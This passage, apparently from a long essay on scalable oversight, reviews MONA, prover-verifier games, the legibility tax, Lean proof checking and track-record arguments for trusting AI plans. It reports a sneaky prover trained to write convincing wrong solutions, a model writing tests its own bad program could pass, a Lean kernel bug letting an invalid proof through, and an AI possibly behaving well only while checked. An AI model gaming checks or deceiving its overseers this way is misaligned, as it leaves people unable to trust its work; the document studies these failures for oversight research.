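| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval didn't cheat, but it also accomplished very little. Heath says this may only show that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a capable agent or one that cheated. For now, MONA's good results in this game depend on approval calculated from a perfect player, which no real overseer can supply.

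### Could a model trained this way outperform people?

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a program trained with MONA would struggle to find Move 37, and might never find it, because people didn't foresee what the move would achieve. They also say MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. In January 2025 they advised developers not to use it on the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could still mostly notice and correct. They meant MONA for later systems, where developers can't trust the measured results and can't tolerate even a few hidden failures.

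Farquhar and colleagues still think a model trained with MONA could be much better than people at many tasks. A chess player might judge positions well but have time to consider only five moves. If a program lists all thirty legal moves and she says how well she would expect to do after each, the program can play the one she rates highest. Whenever the best move was not among her five, the program plays better than she would have. They prove a general version of this. If the approval for each action equals how well an expert would really do by taking over afterwards, the trained model does at least as well as the expert from every situation. If the approval instead reflects how well a perfect player would do, the model plays perfectly.

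The proof is sound, but it assumes that the expert's estimates are right. Experts misjudged Move 37 even after they had seen it. Correct estimates can also cause a problem, because a brilliant move may pay off only if brilliant moves follow. An expert could correctly judge that *she* would do badly after such a move, and the model would learn not to play it.

MONA therefore keeps good plans that people failed to think of but can recognise, and loses good plans that they can't recognise. If Christiano is right about how easy checking is, the first group is large and MONA loses fairly little. If Yudkowsky is right, it loses most of what people wanted a superhuman planner for. Nobody has measured the size of either group on a realistic task.

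### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

An overseer's judgement can also improve. Top players understood Move 37 after the game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to produce this kind of understanding on purpose in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They worked with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without human games and plays far better than any person.

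The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network, each a pattern in its internal numbers that goes with a certain kind of plan. They kept a concept only if it contained something found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI program that didn't know the concept could learn it from examples. Then they chose chess positions that illustrated each concept.

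Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700, among the best players in the world. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
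| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each saw only 12 or 16 positions at each stage, so the fourth's gain amounts to one extra position. Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Schut and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the lesson, and they acknowledge that some positions may have been harder than others. The two tests had also removed any concept that another program couldn't learn. The study is decent evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it doesn't show what share.

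The grandmasters' comments suggest that they did more than copy AlphaZero's moves. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat the bishop afterwards. The pawn move left a weakness near the black king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile in one line. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After studying the calculations, he called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained how the pawn move had hurt Black. He solved none of the four positions for that concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

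Other results were less encouraging. One grandmaster, working on a different concept, found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but not in a new position afterwards. Several times the players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because they fell back on strategies they knew better. An overseer could likewise reject a plan even after learning the idea behind it.

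Chess also suits this kind of teaching because strong programs can confirm that a move is good, the pupils had spent their lives on the game, and a lesson takes only hours. Someone who wanted an AI to teach them a new idea about managing an economy would have none of these advantages.

Even so, the study suggests that some of the loss from refusing strange plans is temporary, if someone keeps and studies the plans. An overseer who only vets finished plans can do this, because the system still produces the ones she refuses. MONA would leave far fewer to study. Schut and colleagues could find new ideas in AlphaZero because its developers had trained it to win, whether or not anyone understood its moves.

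## Training solutions to be easy to check

MONA limits a model to plans whose value its overseer can already see. A prover-verifier game lets the model solve a problem any way it can, but rewards it for writing up the solution so that a much weaker checker can tell whether it is right.

The idea comes from interactive proofs, which theoretical computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weak but honest verifier that the answer to a question is yes. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and the verifier can multiply but can't factorise. The prover sends 83 and 97, and the verifier multiplies them to get 8,051. If the question were about 8,053, which is prime, no pair of smaller whole numbers would pass the test. So the verifier learns something it couldn't have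 worked out alone, without having to trust the prover.

A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the true answer is yes, and sound if no prover can ever convince it when the true answer is no. The multiplication test is both. A verifier that accepts everything is complete but not sound, and one that rejects everything is sound but not complete. An overseer whose checks are incomplete will reject some good plans, and one whose checks are unsound will accept some bad ones.

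### Learning what counts as a proof

Nobody knows how to write a test as good as multiplication for most of what AI systems produce. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a neural network, the verifier, to learn one. They rewarded the verifier for answering correctly and a second network, the prover, for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not that answer was correct.

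In one task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in a ten-by-ten image. It could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to choose which part. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus when it was the colour the prover was arguing for. Otherwise, the prover sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like a plus of that colour, and the verifier learned to check there and reject the prover's claim.

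Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected nearly all false claims. A second verifier, trained with a prover that always helped it, rejected none. It had learned to accept whatever the prover sent, which worked well until the prover was rewarded for convincing it of false claims.

They also proved that it matters who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn what its messages reveal, so a prover that is rewarded for a yes whether or not it is correct does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, it must handle the most persuasive message the prover can find, so its best choice is a test that no misleading message can pass. The proof assumes that such a test exists and that the verifier can carry it out. An overseer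 who announces in advance what a plan must show is in a similar position to the verifier that commits first, but she may not have such a test.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models and grade-school mathematics. Their prover had to choose an answer from many possible ones and write a solution to support it. Both players came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much compute as the verifier's. One model played the prover in two roles. In both, it had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

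A round of what they call checkability training goes like this:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect according to an answer key.
2. They train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect solutions to the same problem.
3. They freeze the verifier and train the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning, on a separate set of problems.
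4. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting state and begin the next round.

A false solution that fools the verifier in one round therefore becomes part of its lessons for the next.

The prover writes a batch of solutions for each problem in each role. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of its batch. The reward is

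*c* × *u* × *V*′ if *V*′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise.

Here *c* is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and *u* is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which average 2.

| Solution | Correct? | Score | *V*′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
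| B | No | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | Yes | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | No | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, solution C is correct but earns −1, the same as the wrong solution D, because the verifier didn't find it convincing. This is a strong legibility requirement, since a correct solution that the verifier can't follow earns no more than a wrong one.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. The helpful prover got the verifier's score for any correct solution, however unconvincing, and a fixed penalty for any incorrect one. Training went worse. They suspect that the two prover roles soon developed different styles, so the verifier could tell which role had written a solution and didn't have to learn to find mistakes.

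### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues restate completeness and soundness for worked solutions. Here, *h*(*x*) is the helpful prover's solution to problem *x*, and *v*(*x*, *z*) is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution *z*.

- Completeness: for every problem *x*, *h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover *p* from the same family of models as *h*, and every problem *x*, if *p*(*x*) is incorrect then *v*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) = 0.

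Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness also requires the prover to get everything right. If a student solves seven problems out of ten and shows enough working for the teacher to pass those seven and fail the other three, her work is fully checkable but not complete by this definition. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept whatever the prover gets right.

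Kirchner and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, when the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium (no player can gain by changing strategy) exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. The main idea of the proof is that if either property failed, some player could do better. If the helpful prover gave a wrong answer to some problem, it could get more reward by giving a right one. If the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover would gain by using that solution, and the verifier would then be making an avoidable error.

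The theorem assumes that the prover can produce any solution to any problem, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. It also assumes that a prover always earns more for doing its assigned job than for failing at it, and more for doing it convincingly. The reward that worked best in practice violates this last assumption, as solutions C and D show.

The proof makes a larger assumption, that the verifier could in principle score every solution perfectly. Whether that holds is most of what an overseer would like to know. The theorem shows that if the verifier is capable of perfect scoring, the game's incentives favour it, but not that a weak verifier can keep up with a strong model. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that training real models is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

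The gap is wider when the verifier is a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas a person can misjudge even a prescribed check.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that tolerating some error can also break the link between equilibrium and a valid proof in Anil and colleagues' game. In their counterexample, most questions are of a single kind whose true answer is yes. A verifier that minimises its average loss then answers yes to nearly everything, and the game reaches equilibrium there even though a valid proof system exists. Hammond and Adam-Day restore the link by having the players minimise their worst-case loss instead of their average loss. An overseer with a good average record could likewise be wrong almost every time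 about some rare kind of plan.

### The legibility tax

The phrase "legibility tax" comes from an idea of Jan Leike, one of Kirchner's co-authors, although his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) doesn't use the phrase. Leike says that a model has a performance tax if making it safer lowers its score on some task. He suggests measuring the tax by the extra computing the safer model needs to make up the difference. For example, if it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

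Kim and Lee report that the prover in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment solved about 80% of the problems when trained only for correctness and about 60% after checkability training. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) adds that checkability training kept half of the accuracy gain from training only for correctness, which would put the starting model at around 40%.

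By Leike's measure, the tax is at least about 100%. If the legible model's attempts at a problem were independent, and something reliably picked out a correct one, two attempts would solve 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the problems. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so it would probably need more than two attempts.

The researchers then tested whether the training that lowered accuracy had made solutions easier for people to check. They asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The judges received no feedback on their answers. Each judge saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions, and the study left out problems for which a model had produced only correct or only incorrect ones. After dropping four judges who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

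According to OpenAI, judges made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on solutions from less heavily trained models. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where an overseer most needs to catch mistakes. Under checkability training, judges became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, and many more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct.

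It is less obvious whether the overseer should prefer this model to the 80% one. Suppose the judges are wrong about 15% of the checkable solutions and 30% of the others. The exact rates are invented, but the doubling is not.

| Out of 100 problems | Trained for correctness alone | Trained for checkability |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions written | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong solutions written | 20 | 40 |
| Right solutions accepted | 56 | 51 |
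| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 | 6 |

The judges let the same number of wrong solutions through from both models, because the more accurate model makes half as many mistakes but the judges are twice as likely to miss each one. They also accept more right solutions from the more accurate model, and would do so until their error rate on checkable solutions passed 20%. So an overseer filtering out honest mistakes may gain nothing from the legible model. This comparison is rough because judges may be better at spotting wrong solutions than at recognising right ones, and the study didn't use an ordinary mix of problems.

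There are better reasons to accept the legibility tax. If training for correctness alone continues until judges can only guess, their approval is no evidence that a solution is correct, and the overseer again has to trust the model. A model may also write some wrong solutions to deceive, and its usual accuracy gives little assurance against those.

The 20-point gap may also overstate how much legibility reduces accuracy. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because the same model was learning to be sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were more readable, but they knew of no principled way to choose a stopping point. Kim and Lee found a larger loss of accuracy when they ran a similar game with much smaller models. Their solver reached 57.0% when they trained it for correctness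 and 22.3% in the game.

Developers may be unwilling to accept even a small tax. Leike thinks a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He thinks developers could accept a much larger tax on a model that does safety research, perhaps ten or a hundred times the original computing cost, because that model isn't competing for customers.

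### How strong the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes, which they measured by the computing used in initial training.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improves, and the verifier becomes harder to fool |
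| Equal | A strong prover with poor legibility, and a verifier that doesn't become harder to fool |

With a very weak checker, the prover wrote gibberish rather than very simple solutions. When asked how old somebody's father was, it repeatedly said it would introduce some useful notation, then gave the age in dollars. A checker that can't follow any explanation can't reward the clear ones, so the prover learns whatever happens to raise the score.

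The failure of the equal-sized verifier is harder to explain. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They can't rule out that other training settings would have worked for the largest and smallest verifiers.

Within the range of sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested each one by training separate provers to fool it. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within the 8,000 training steps allowed against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, but some still succeeded against one a thousandth of its size until the fourth round. The researchers note that these attacks are far from a complete test.

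To make plans legible to people, a developer would need to know where people fall on this scale, which nobody knows yet. Their position probably varies with the task. Someone who easily follows a school mathematics problem may be as limited as the smallest verifier when reading about the design of a computer chip.

### Wrong solutions that look right

The sneaky prover was trained to produce false legibility, and it got better at this over time. Early in training, one of its wrong solutions to a question about a lemonade stall digressed into why the stallholder might want to sell lemonade. A later wrong solution, to a question about sharing the cost of paint, set out every step in the right order but calculated 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Because of this error, the solution had the two flatmates buying four gallons of paint when they needed only three.

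Kirchner and colleagues measured the change by having GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The lowest-rated portion stayed bad in every round, so there was still a flaw to find. The average rating rose from round to round, which means more of the text around the flaw was sound.

People also found the later sneaky solutions harder to catch, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from a pilot study that the researchers call "potentially flawed", in which ten judges had a minute for each solution. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice may have hidden some of the decline in their accuracy, or tiredness may have exaggerated it.

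The human results for the equal-sized verifier and for a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier come from the same pilot. The finding that people could judge the helpful prover's solutions more easily comes from the main study and doesn't depend on the pilot.

The experiment with the convincingness-only prover is the closest of these to a developer training on approval. The prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score, and with a weak enough verifier it eventually gave right answers less than 20% of the time while its scores stayed high. The researchers ended each round when that happened and added the prover's solutions to the verifier's training data. In later rounds the collapse generally took longer, and with some of the larger verifiers it eventually didn't happen at all during a run. But in the pilot, people were not significantly better at judging the prover's solutions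 after three rounds than after one.

Even here, the researchers used the answer key to teach the verifier which solutions were wrong. A developer who had only an overseer's approval to go by couldn't do that.

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that how easily a small model could judge a solution carried over to people at all. This transfer makes the method attractive, since small models are much cheaper than human judges. It also means that a prover trained to fool a small model may have learned something about fooling people. Hammond and Adam-Day raise this worry about prover-verifier games in general, because part of the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

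*Verify to Amplify* (2026) avoids that danger by training only the verifier and not the model that writes the reasoning. The verifier judges reasoning one step at a time, and the paper's formal guarantees cover reasoning written by an adversary.

### Harder problems without an answer key

Grade-school mathematics suits this method unusually well. Every problem has a known answer, the solutions follow a few standard patterns, and adults struggle to check them only when time is short. More time may not help an overseer who doesn't understand a plan. Grade-school problems also have few steps that only a strong model could fill in, but *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can skip such steps and still be coherent line by line.

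In some fields the prover may have no explanation to give. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain. Nguyen's paediatrician, who can see at a glance that a baby is ill, would do badly in a prover-verifier game for the same reason.

Comparing only the final answer with the answer key is also a crude test of correctness. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right number through bad logic or lucky errors, and that a proof problem has no number to match. They had mathematicians score a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a verifier to predict those scores. They then rewarded a model for writing proofs that the verifier rated highly.

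The verifier could have predicted a low score correctly and then invented faults to justify it, so Shao and colleagues trained another model to check that the faults it reported were real. They also had to keep improving the verifier, because better proofs contain subtler errors. They ran it many times on each new proof and used the faults that a second check confirmed as labels for its next round of training. By the last two rounds, they no longer needed people to label any proofs.

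The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the proofs.

This is good evidence that a trained checker can replace an answer key once experts have shown it what to look for. It also suggests that requiring a full argument needn't make a model weak when the task calls for one. But the verifier was no weaker than the prover, and in the final tests a single model served as both. Shao and colleagues didn't measure whether a less capable reader could find the errors, and Kirchner and colleagues' result with an equal-sized verifier is a reason not to assume so.

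Hammond and Adam-Day used a weaker verifier and a task closer to ordinary work. They gave GPT-4o mini Python programs that were either correct or contained a subtle bug, and let it exchange messages with the larger GPT-4o before judging them. The best versions of the game improved its accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The gain is modest, and the study tested only models, not people.

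Some of the legibility tax may arise because Kirchner and colleagues' prover had to reason and explain in the same text. Kim and Lee list the lack of reasoning before the proof as a possible cause. When they had one model solve the problems and another rewrite its solutions for the verifier, accuracy stayed at 56.9%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

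## Accepting a solution without following how it was found

One way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model solve a problem and another explain it, as Kim and Lee did. An overseer might also accept a computer-checked proof or rely on how often the system has been right before, but with any of these methods she still has to take something on trust.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

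Kim and Lee call their method a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first trained a small language model, the solver, only to get school mathematics problems right, and then left it fixed. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work as a clear step-by-step solution, and a smaller verifier learned to score the result. In its honest role, the translator was penalized if its final answer differed from the solver's. It also had a sneaky role, in which it was given the right answer and argued for a different one.

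A theorem similar to the one for the original game shows that, at equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every translation with a right answer and rejects every solution with a wrong one. The proof again assumes that the verifier could in principle score everything perfectly.

The accuracy figures come from 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
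|---|---|
| Before any training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The last row probably makes the ordinary game look worse than it is. As Kim and Lee acknowledge, the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, whereas the translator started from a complete worked solution. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary prover a scratchpad and show the verifier only the proof it wrote afterwards.

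One of Kim and Lee's samples gives some reason to doubt that the translations are easy for people to check. The problem asks for the total number of books a librarian lent over two days, if she lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before its training, the translator wrote out every step, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it worked out the 42 and the 126 and then wrote "Answer: 168". The sneaky version from the same round took the same two steps and wrote "Answer: 126 books". Both leave out the addition, which is the only step that separates the right solution from the wrong one. Anyone can supply it here, but a reader of a harder proof might not be able to fill in a missing step.

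Kim and Lee also use "faithful" in a weak sense, calling a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, whether or not it gives the solver's reasons. Their instructions tell the translator to use the same reasoning too, but the reward compares only the answers. If the solver had guessed, the translator could still earn the full reward by writing a tidy calculation that reaches the same answer. This is harmless in arithmetic, but it matters for a plan to build a reservoir, because the translator could keep the recommended site and drop the rainfall forecast behind the recommendation.

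Some solutions, perhaps including Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, may have no readable translation. In other cases, nobody has tried very hard to write one. theHigherGeometer quotes a commentator on OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts who found most of them hard to read even for experts. The commentator said a colleague had got a better-written version of one by asking Claude, and wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition in future releases. If a rewrite is all it takes, making those papers legible would require only a little computing and wouldn't reduce their accuracy.

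### What a proof checker guarantees

An overseer using Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, does not need a readable argument. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he checks his own papers with Lean, mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of verified mathematics. A person or AI writes a precise statement in Lean and then a proof of it. A part of Lean called the kernel checks each step of the proof against fixed rules of logic.

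Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel "untrusted search". A model can look for a proof by intuition, by trial and error or by methods no one could describe, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof. The model therefore doesn't have to reason in a way people can follow, as long as it produces a formal proof. Producing one takes extra work, though computing power can do much of it.

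"Lean accepted it" can mean several things. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

1. Two blue ticks appear beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. The theorem may still rest on an earlier result that someone left unfinished.
2. A command lists every assumption the theorem depends on, including those of earlier results. An unfinished proof shows up in this list.
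3. A program called lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. It catches some tricks for adding a theorem that the kernel never saw.
4. In the strictest check, a person writes the statement in a separate file. A program called comparator builds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

The reference recommends the last check only for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. But it also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, because assuming they contain only honest mistakes is unsafe.

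Even the strictest check depends on the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. According to the developers' own account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they had a fix an hour later.

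A second checker offers some protection. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that anyone can export a proof and run it through a separate program, such as Nanoda. The release note for the fix, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), confirms that Nanoda didn't have the bug. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in Nanoda. Two programs are unlikely to have the same bug by accident, but someone who wants to fool both can look for a weakness in each.

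This matters most if a developer trains a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proofs, because a model that found such a bug by chance would learn to use it again. The best defence is probably a checker that has itself been proved correct, like two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof.

### Checking what the proof is about

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. This version states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is 3 or more. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

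That mistake would do little damage, because no one could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone defines "twin prime" so badly that no number qualifies. Then any claim about all twin primes is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

So people have to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a result from the OpenAI release about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The result's paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines of Lean and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. An overseer who can read those lines can know exactly what the model has proved.

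Other statements are much longer because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

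He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. If the list were missing a group, the theorem would be false and have no proof. This is a good argument against accidental slips in a theorem that experts already believed, but it would be weak for a new theorem whose statement came from the same model as the proof, since the model might have settled on a statement it could prove.

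People can easily overestimate how much of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts a computer has checked. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but warned that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the papers. In November, Xena put the share with at least some Lean code at around 45%, and found that in about 38 of 290 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from its fifth section. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

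A more recent case is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, roughly the claim that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. OpenAI posted six papers on it, dated 4 December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also include the claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the proof Lean checked does not cover.

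The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues add that 14 more papers needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. A proof checker catches sign errors that a tired reader can miss. Such an error can also spread to results that depend on the flawed one. OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, for example, depends on two other new results from the same release.

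Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but that counts only the errors people found within a day.

Ordinary plans are harder to check this way because someone has to write the goal as a formal statement and can easily miss a requirement. For example, if the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input. In MONA's programming experiment, a model exploited a similar gap by writing tests that its own bad program could pass.

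For a dam, the specification would have to describe the rock underneath. An engineer could prove that the dam holds if the rock is as strong as the survey found, but Lean can't check the survey. The overseer could skip the calculations but would still need to judge the assumptions, which may be where most of the risk is.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians now accept some theorems whose proofs they can't follow. For example, OpenAI's model found solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in which some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven mathematicians who work on formal proofs call the written argument "mostly incomprehensible" but say there is little doubt that the result is right, because it came with a Lean proof.

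So with mechanical checking, people can accept a correct solution that they would have rejected under a legibility requirement. But Avigad and colleagues call the bare formal proof a mixed blessing, partly because focusing only on correctness discourages the understanding that the prize was meant to encourage.

They are blunter about checked proofs of theorems that nobody doubted. Anthropic's model wrote 13 million lines of Lean to verify Fermat's Last Theorem, and they think the code probably has little lasting value. Xena's author found that just compiling it took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, after his own computer couldn't do it. Another company used AI to formalise results about packing spheres, competing with a team already working on them. The team found it easier to discard the AI's code and start again than to clean it up.

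Avigad and colleagues want formal proofs that people can generalise, reuse and connect to other fields, and they think a bad formalisation of known results is worse than none. They aren't against AI, and they praise two AI results that added to understanding and that other mathematicians later built on, one on the unit distance problem and one on the zeros of the zeta function.

Their complaint suggests that legibility matters even when a plan works, because somebody may have to repair or adapt it later. A company could run a warehouse on software that a computer has proved correct but no one can read. If the company starts selling frozen food, its engineers will have to change the software themselves or ask the AI for a new version, and each time they ask, they become more dependent on the AI.

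In mathematics, people can accept a result before they understand it. The commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer expects people to read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write clear versions, and says each step "will take time". That delay does no damage with a theorem, but it might with a plan that someone has already carried out.

### Relying on a track record

An overseer with no proof to check can still look at results. People do this all the time with experts they can't follow, and some philosophers think it is enough for AI too. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London pointed out that doctors had prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. The argument goes roughly like this:

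1. An overseer usually wants to understand a plan because understanding is evidence that the plan will work.
2. If nearly all of a system's past plans worked, and the new plan is of the same kind, that is also evidence that the new plan will work.
3. This evidence can be stronger than anything she would learn by reading an explanation, especially one she can't fully assess.
4. So she can be justified in accepting a plan without understanding it.

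The first step leaves out some of what people want from reasons. A prisoner who is refused parole won't be satisfied to hear that the system is right 99% of the time. He wants to know why it rated him dangerous, partly so he can dispute it. The warehouse engineers also needed to understand their software for reasons other than checking that it worked.

When all that matters is whether a plan works, the overseer can calculate how long a record the second step needs. If each plan fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the overseer needs that chance to be below 5%, which takes about 3/*p* successes in a row when *p* is small. If a failure does *L* times as much harm as a success does good, accepting plans is worthwhile on average only when *p* is below 1/(1 + *L*).

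| Cost of a failure, relative to the value of a success | Highest failure rate worth accepting | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 8 |
| 100 times | 1% | about 300 |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The first row matches the earlier example of 1,000 plans. A depot that plans ten delivery routes a day would have 300 results in a month, but a town that builds a reservoir every fifty years will never have enough of them.

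The record also has to show real results soon enough to be useful. Spruce plantations had an excellent record for nearly a century before the soil was depleted.

Novelty is a harder problem. Thirty thousand good routes in dry weather are weak evidence about routes on the first day of snow. The overseer can at least see the snow, but a route might look like all the others and depend on a bridge that opened last week, and she would have to understand the route to notice. The argument's second step can therefore bring back the need for legibility, because an overseer who can't follow a plan may also be unable to tell whether the earlier results apply to it.

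An AI's record can also mislead because an AI, unlike aspirin, might be able to tell when people are checking its work and behave well only while they check. In that case, its record would be weak evidence of how it would handle an important plan that it knows nobody will check.

Even a large record may not show how reliable a system is. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems. By Leech and colleagues' figures, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 in its release as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. Someone who counts only the three withdrawn papers as failures might call the model more than 99% reliable. The overseer needs to know how often the papers the model puts forward are right, and nobody will know that until people or computers have checked the rest.

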